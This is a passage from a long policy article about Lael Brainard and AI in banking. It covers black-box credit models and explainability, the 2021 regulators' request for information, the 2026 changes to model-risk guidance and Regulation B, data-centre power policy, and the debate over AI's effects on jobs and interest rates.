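Better tools test combinations of changes. A common method, Shapley values, averages the effect of each detail over every order in which the details could change. It would attribute 12.5 points each to the balances and the new accounts and only 5 to the job, which is a fair account of the decision. But real credit models can have hundreds of inputs, so the tools have to approximate. Their results also depend on which typical borrower they compare Dana with. In 2022 the research group FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested several of these tools on credit models. Some were good at finding the factors behind a rejection, but none was best on every test.

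### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should not use black boxes for such decisions at all. Brainard cited her paper *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018) in two notes to the 2021 speech. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and the lender could use that instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some applicants, and the lender may not know which ones.

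Rudin argues that black boxes often predict no better than interpretable models, contrary to the usual objection, when data come in tables with meaningful columns, as credit records do. In 2018 her team entered a contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain a black box that predicted whether borrowers would repay. The team built an interpretable model instead and found that it was about as accurate.

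Her argument is weaker for other uses. Interpretable models are much harder to build for images or free text, and criminals would find a readable fraud detector easier to evade. Lenders also worry that competitors would copy a model anyone can read. One contest isn't enough to show whether black-box models do better with the newer kinds of data that might help people without a credit record.

Brainard took the middle position that the right choice depended on the use. That is sensible for a bank's models as a whole, but she never said whether a lender could rely on a post hoc explanation when it turned someone down. Rudin has the better case on that question, at least when an interpretable model predicts about as well as an opaque one. The law requires lenders to give their true reasons, and an applicant who gets a plausible but wrong one may waste a year, as Dana did.

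### The 2021 request for information

In January 2021, Brainard said that the banking agencies were working on a possible joint request for information about AI. The Federal Reserve, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the regulators of national banks, insured deposits and credit unions issued it on 29 March. According to RegReport's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021), its subjects included banks' uses of AI, their controls and the difficulties of adopting it. The agencies also asked whether banks needed clearer rules, according to ABA Banking Journal (2021). Several of their 17 questions were about explanations and fair lending. They allowed 60 days for comments and later extended the deadline to July.

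Some banks suspected that the questions were the first step towards regulation. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a Risk.net article, reported concern that new rules would stifle promising methods. In their replies, the main banking associations mostly argued that SR 11-7 and existing law already covered AI, and asked the agencies to apply them flexibly. Brainard had taken a similar position in 2018, but the banks paid less attention to its weak point, which was the need to give applicants a reason for a lending decision.

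Fair-lending groups wanted firmer rules. In a Brookings paper that December, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-authors objected that the guidance on model risk was mainly about a bank's own losses, and wanted regulators to count discrimination against customers as a model risk too. They also wanted lenders to look for alternative models that predicted about as well but did less harm to protected groups. This would have dealt with the kind of bias in Brainard's health-care example, which a better explanation might not have fixed. That model predicted spending when it should have predicted need, and an interpretable model that predicted spending would have had the same bias.

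The request did not lead to a joint rule on AI. The closest the agencies came was a 2024 rule on computer valuations of homes, which Congress had told them to write in 2010. Of the agencies acting alone, the CFPB went furthest, saying in a May 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting an application even if their algorithm is too complex for them to understand. Brainard had been less definite in 2018, when she said that the law "implies finding a way to explain AI decisions".

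### How the rules stand in late 2026

The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the main changes in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is now aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agents that act on their own, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. It still covers the kind of machine-learning credit model that Brainard discussed.

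The agencies also promised another request for information, which would cover generative AI and AI agents. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). In September the agencies also proposed new guidance on outside vendors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

Brainard's idea of matching scrutiny to the stakes has lasted better than SR 11-7 itself. In July 2026 Bowman, the Vice Chair for Supervision, called for lighter oversight of low-risk AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the OCC and the Trump administration call "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) argues that a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps staff write drafts. But the framework sets no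 binding standards and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Patrick Harker, who was president of the Philadelphia Fed when Brainard gave her 2018 speech in the city, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can still rely largely on existing tools to keep banks' AI safe. Examiners now have less power to make banks comply, at least under the model guidance.

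The law on disparate impact has changed more. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test". A lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if its policy had a discriminatory effect that it could not justify. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from such tests. That November the CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B, and it adopted the change in April 2026. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The new rule took effect on 21 July, though the CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its supervision, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

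The legal argument is about what Congress meant in 1974. The CFPB holds that the act bans only intentional discrimination, because it lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other civil-rights laws. The old regulation cited the act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test. The change matters for AI because a model that picks up bias from old data has no intent, so the effects test was the part of the act best suited to catching it. Lenders must still give applicants an adverse action notice, since the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends other provisions. But a notice gives the reasons for only one applicant's decision, and showing that a model hurts a group requires data on many applicants.

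These changes show that Brainard's choice to rely on existing rules carried a risk, because a later administration can weaken them. A new rule on AI might not have been much safer, since the CFPB adopted its change only five months after proposing it.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The plaintiffs include firms that test credit models for bias, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers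 filed the second suit in October. Odette Williamson, a colleague of their lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center, said that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products", quoted in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Lenders cannot ignore disparate impact even if both suits fail. It remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). A bank's mortgage model can therefore still break federal law through its effects alone. Under the new rule, its car-loan model can break only state law that way, in states that prohibit disparate impact.

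## AI infrastructure at the National Economic Council, and her later account of the AI economy

On 14 February 2023, President Biden chose Brainard to run the NEC, according to Rugaber and Boak's *Biden names Fed Vice Chair Lael Brainard as new head* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank failed the next month. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. On 1 May regulators sold a third failed bank, First Republic, to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. The sale protected depositors but was awkward for Brainard, because the NEC director also chairs the White House Competition Council, which Biden had created in 2021 to make markets less concentrated.

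Congress had approved large subsidies for semiconductors and clean energy in 2022, so Brainard's job was to help carry them out. She told The Wire China that a Chinese share above 70% of world production, at any stage of a supply chain, was a warning sign. In May 2024 Biden raised tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese imports, taking the rate on electric cars from 25% to 100%. Brainard defended the increases in the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lael Brainard*, a public interview from about September 2024. She argued that tariffs on every country would amount to a sales tax on middle-class families, while Biden's covered only a few industries that China subsidised heavily. She understated their reach a little, since they also covered port cranes and syringes.

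The policy bore little resemblance to what her critics in 2020 had expected of her. In The Wire China interview, she conceded that American officials had given too little weight to the chance that China would grow rich without liberalising. By her own account, given years later, she had argued under Obama for emergency limits on some Chinese imports, but lost. In July 2025 Congress cut short the policy's tax credits for electric cars, wind and solar power.

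### How AI reached her desk

Other people ran most of Biden's AI policy. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and gave dozens of other tasks to federal departments. It also made Brainard, as NEC director, a member of a new White House AI Council, along with most of the cabinet. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, chaired the council. Brainard had no programme of her own, and the task of studying AI's effect on employment went to the Council of Economic Advisers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

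The NEC took up AI partly because of competition with China. Brainard told The Wire China that officials chose strategic industries by asking which technologies would help the military and which would spread to other sectors. Advanced chips and the machines that make them met both tests because AI depends on them. She and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, held joint cabinet-level meetings on China and sent Biden joint recommendations. She would have liked to debate economic questions with the president in person more often, but his staff had settled his routine before she arrived.

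By 2024 electricity had become a more pressing problem. A developer can build a data centre in about two years, while a long power line can take a decade. In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, estimated that data centres used about 4% of American electricity and would use between 4.6% and 9.1% by 2030. People usually quoted the 9%, the top of the range, though at the bottom the share would hardly change. Third Way, a centrist think tank, reports that analysts expect the 4% share to double in five years.

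### The September 2024 roundtable

On 12 September 2024 the White House brought technology and power companies together to discuss the problem. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and senior executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The power companies AES and Exelon came too, as did the head of EPRI. Brainard attended with her deputy, Navtej Dhillon, and two other NEC officials, according to the White House, which announced these steps afterwards:

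| Measure | What it did |
|---|---|
| Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure | Coordinated policy across departments, gave developers a single contact in each agency and looked for laws that needed changing |
| Help with permits | Set timetables for federal decisions and paid agencies to speed up reviews of clean-energy projects that supply data centres |
| Energy Department team | Guided developers to existing loans, grants and tax credits |
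| Closed coal plants | Shared advice on reusing the sites and their grid connections |
| Army Corps of Engineers | Identified ready-made general permits that data centres could use |
| Company pledges | Large cloud companies repeated their promises to reach net zero emissions and buy clean power |

The NEC led the task force jointly with the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office. Otherwise, the White House announced the measures collectively and credited none to Brainard. The measures were modest because they mostly helped developers make better use of existing laws and money.

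The administration argued that if companies built their data centres abroad for lack of electricity, the United States would have less control over a technology with military uses. It also argued that building them at home would employ electricians and pipefitters, and that the companies' demand for clean power would help pay for new wind, solar and nuclear plants.

In her Council on Foreign Relations interview, Brainard said much the same about security and power, and added that American leadership in AI would help protect democracy. She doubted that the country could keep its lead without the subsidies for chip factories, clean energy and broadband. She hoped AI would bring breakthroughs in health care and better detection of fraud, but said its spread through the economy was at "its most nascent stages".

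The argument that data centres create jobs was the weakest part of the case for them, because construction lasts a few years and a finished centre needs few staff. Brainard later made this shortage of permanent jobs central to her account of the AI economy.

### Who pays for the power

On 4 October 2024, 35 consumer, environmental, labour and technology groups wrote to Biden, his chief of staff Jeff Zients and Brainard to object. In the letter, which the National Consumer Law Center (2024) published, they complained that the White House had heard from the companies and not from the people who would live near data centres or share a grid with them. The official list of participants includes no consumer, labour or environmental groups.

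They expected households to pay more for electricity. Demand from data centres can raise or lower the price. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so fixed costs add 10 cents to each one. If data centres buy another 2.5 billion, that falls to 8 cents and everyone gains. But if serving them takes another $400 million a year in power lines and generators, and all customers share the bill, it rises to 11.2 cents.

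According to Fortune (2026), EPRI researchers have found cases of the first kind, in which higher demand lowered prices, though the pattern may not last. There is also evidence of the second. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, the country's largest grid operator, estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction, in which PJM pays power stations to be available when needed. Average national electricity rates rose 7.1% that year, according to Brookings, but ageing equipment and higher gas prices also contributed. The groups were right about the risk in places where data centres are growing faster than the grid.

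They also feared that data centres would keep coal and gas plants running. Utilities have since put off closing a number of coal plants, although the Trump administration ordered some of them to stay open. Another complaint was about the tax breaks that states and towns give data centres, which federal officials had little power to stop.

Their last objection, which was closer to Brainard's own job, was that the administration was suing Alphabet, Amazon and Meta for breaking competition law while asking them how to speed up their building. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an investor made the opposite complaint to her, that the lawsuits were too harsh on companies the country needed for AI. Brainard would not discuss individual cases. She said that AI required a daunting amount of data and computing power, which a few companies had, but that newcomers still had to be able to enter the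 market. She called it a "complicated balancing act" and left it to the competition authorities. Her reply does not answer the groups' objection. Faster permits are worth most to companies already rich enough to build, and as chair of the Competition Council, Brainard might have asked for something in return.

### The January 2025 order

Biden went further on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, when he ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build data centres for the most advanced AI. He wanted the sites running by the end of 2027. Developers would compete for leases. The winners would pay the full cost of construction and of their power supply, so that other customers' bills did not rise, and add enough new clean power to match their use. These terms met two of the groups' objections, at least on federal land.

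Trump left the order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025. His replacement order also offered federal land and faster permits, but dropped the clean-power condition and favoured gas, coal and nuclear plants. The next day the Energy Department named four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centres and power plants.

### Growth with little hiring

Brainard became a distinguished fellow at Georgetown's Psaros Center for Financial Markets and Policy and a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. In 2026 she led the Kitchen Table Project, which studies why households feel poor while the national figures look healthy. She told Axios in *Why Americans hate the "good" economy* (2026) that people "are feeling squeezed because they are squeezed", and pointed to volatile costs such as food and petrol.

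Brainard set out her view of AI in a speech at a symposium for central bankers on 3 December 2025. The Global Interdependence Center, a non-profit group in Philadelphia, published it as *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (2025). She thought AI could raise productivity growth for a decade or more, much as electricity once did. She also wanted to explain why the economy at the time was growing well while companies hired so few people.

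Her answer was what she called capital-based unbalanced growth, in which one capital-intensive sector drives growth while others are held back. In William Baumol's 1967 theory of unbalanced growth, which is mainly about labour, productivity rises faster in some industries than in others, and workers gradually move into the slower ones. In Brainard's version, the fast sector draws in capital, which affects everyone else through the cost of borrowing.

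In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to borrow $1 billion for a factory that would employ 2,000 people. It expects to earn 7% a year, so it will go ahead if it can borrow at 6%. AI companies expect to earn 12% from data centres, so they are willing to borrow at higher rates. Their borrowing pushes the interest rate to 8%, and the manufacturer drops its plan. The $1 billion goes to a data centre with 100 permanent staff instead. The country has invested the same amount and may grow faster, but it has 1,900 fewer permanent jobs than if the factory had been built.

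Brainard expected capital-intensive industries such as manufacturing to suffer most from this. She also thought companies outside AI were putting off hiring until they knew what the technology could do. For example, an insurer that may need fewer claims clerks next year has reason not to hire one now, so employment can stall without mass layoffs. She presented this as the early stage of the boom, before AI had spread widely.

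Brainard's account depends on AI companies driving up the cost of capital, which they may not do if they pay for data centres out of profits or if enough foreign savings flow in. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (August 2026), by the Minneapolis Fed's economics writer Jeff Horwich, partly supports her account. It reported that investment in data centres was pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing was offsetting the effect for the time being. Data centres may be crowding out house building, but house building also slows when buyers can't afford homes, whatever AI companies do.

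The jobs figures are ambiguous too. Job creation was near zero over 2025, as Governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), but so was growth in the labour force. If few new people are looking for work, an economy can add hardly any jobs without unemployment rising, even without any effect from AI. Brainard's explanation would be more convincing if hiring had fallen furthest in the occupations most exposed to AI, or if factories had cancelled projects specifically because of borrowing costs. Tariffs were also hurting manufacturers at the time, as she acknowledged.

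### Debt, share prices and remedies

Brainard also saw familiar signs of financial trouble. According to the Georgetown Psaros Center's summary of the speech (2025), AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year, and cloud companies were using a good deal of debt to build. She warned of high share prices, hidden borrowing and companies whose fortunes depended on one another. She also warned of liquidity mismatch, which had led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure and arises when someone pays for a long-lived asset with money that lenders can withdraw quickly.

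Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, wrote about the problem of hidden borrowing in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026). Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees that the financing is a serious danger. He sees little fragility large enough to affect the whole economy and little evidence of large job losses.

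Share prices have since given Brainard's warning some support. Nvidia led another sell-off in technology shares on 16 November 2026, according to the Associated Press page that carries Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). This suggests that investors had become less confident about AI profits, but it doesn't show that borrowers were failing to repay, which was the greater danger she warned of.

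Her proposed remedies were tax policy, worker training and targeted support for industries that were not benefiting from AI. She had reason to look beyond the Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate for the whole economy. An increase of half a percentage point that stops a house builder from starting a project will barely affect a company expecting a 12% return on a data centre. Higher rates meant to cool the AI boom would hurt the industries it was already crowding out. Lower rates would help those industries but encourage even more borrowing for AI.

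If the government borrows to support them, it competes for the same capital and pushes rates up further. Brainard's remedies work together best if taxes cover the cost. While at the NEC, she had already called for higher taxes on large companies and the very rich.

### The Federal Reserve's argument in 2026

The same questions have since divided the Federal Reserve. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to succeed Powell as chair, had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, which would let it grow faster without inflation and allow lower interest rates. Most economists in a Financial Times poll rejected the idea, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*.

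The disagreement depends largely on the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If the neutral rate is 3%, a Federal Reserve rate of 4% slows the economy. But if AI has raised the neutral rate to 4.5%, because companies expect better returns and want to borrow more, the same 4% stimulates it. Philip Jefferson, the Vice Chair, said in November 2026 that permanently faster productivity growth might push rates up in this way, even if inflation fell. Brainard had been less definite, saying that policymakers needed to understand how fast AI was spreading before they could judge productivity, inflation or the neutral rate.

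So far inflation has not supported Warsh's view. Rugaber reports that it accelerated in October 2026 and that smartphone prices rose at their fastest pace on record. Several of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centres for driving up demand for chips, electricity and copper, and many signalled support for further rate increases. Building AI raises costs now, but using it may bring savings later, so Warsh could still be right about the long run.

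In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh said nothing about inflation but spent more time than before on the risks. He calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", as an executive order of September 2026 requires. He said AI might speed up the production of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. But he also said that if returns on the investment disappointed, share prices could fall, the economy could slow and unemployment could rise. Brainard had described a similar danger a year earlier.

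Governor Lisa Cook had raised a harder problem in February, when she said that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without adding slack, the spare capacity that extra spending could put to use. If AI has replaced a bookkeeper, cheaper loans may raise prices without creating another bookkeeping job. The Federal Reserve might then be unable to help, according to Curran's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Cook's argument is another reason for the training and other measures outside the central bank that Brainard had proposed.

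Barr went furthest. One of his February scenarios was a "jobless boom" that would leave many workers "essentially unemployable", Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI doomsday where many workers are 'essentially unemployable' is totally possible*. Governor Christopher Waller thought such fears were overstated and said that AI was "not going to replace us as human beings", according to Bloomberg (2026).

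Barr's scenario is much bleaker than Brainard's, in which weak hiring comes early in the boom. Unemployment was 4.3% in April 2026, unchanged on balance since the previous summer, according to a Federal Reserve speech. A steady rate with few new jobs looks more like Brainard's early stage than Barr's boom, but the pattern would be much the same if AI had little to do with the weak hiring.
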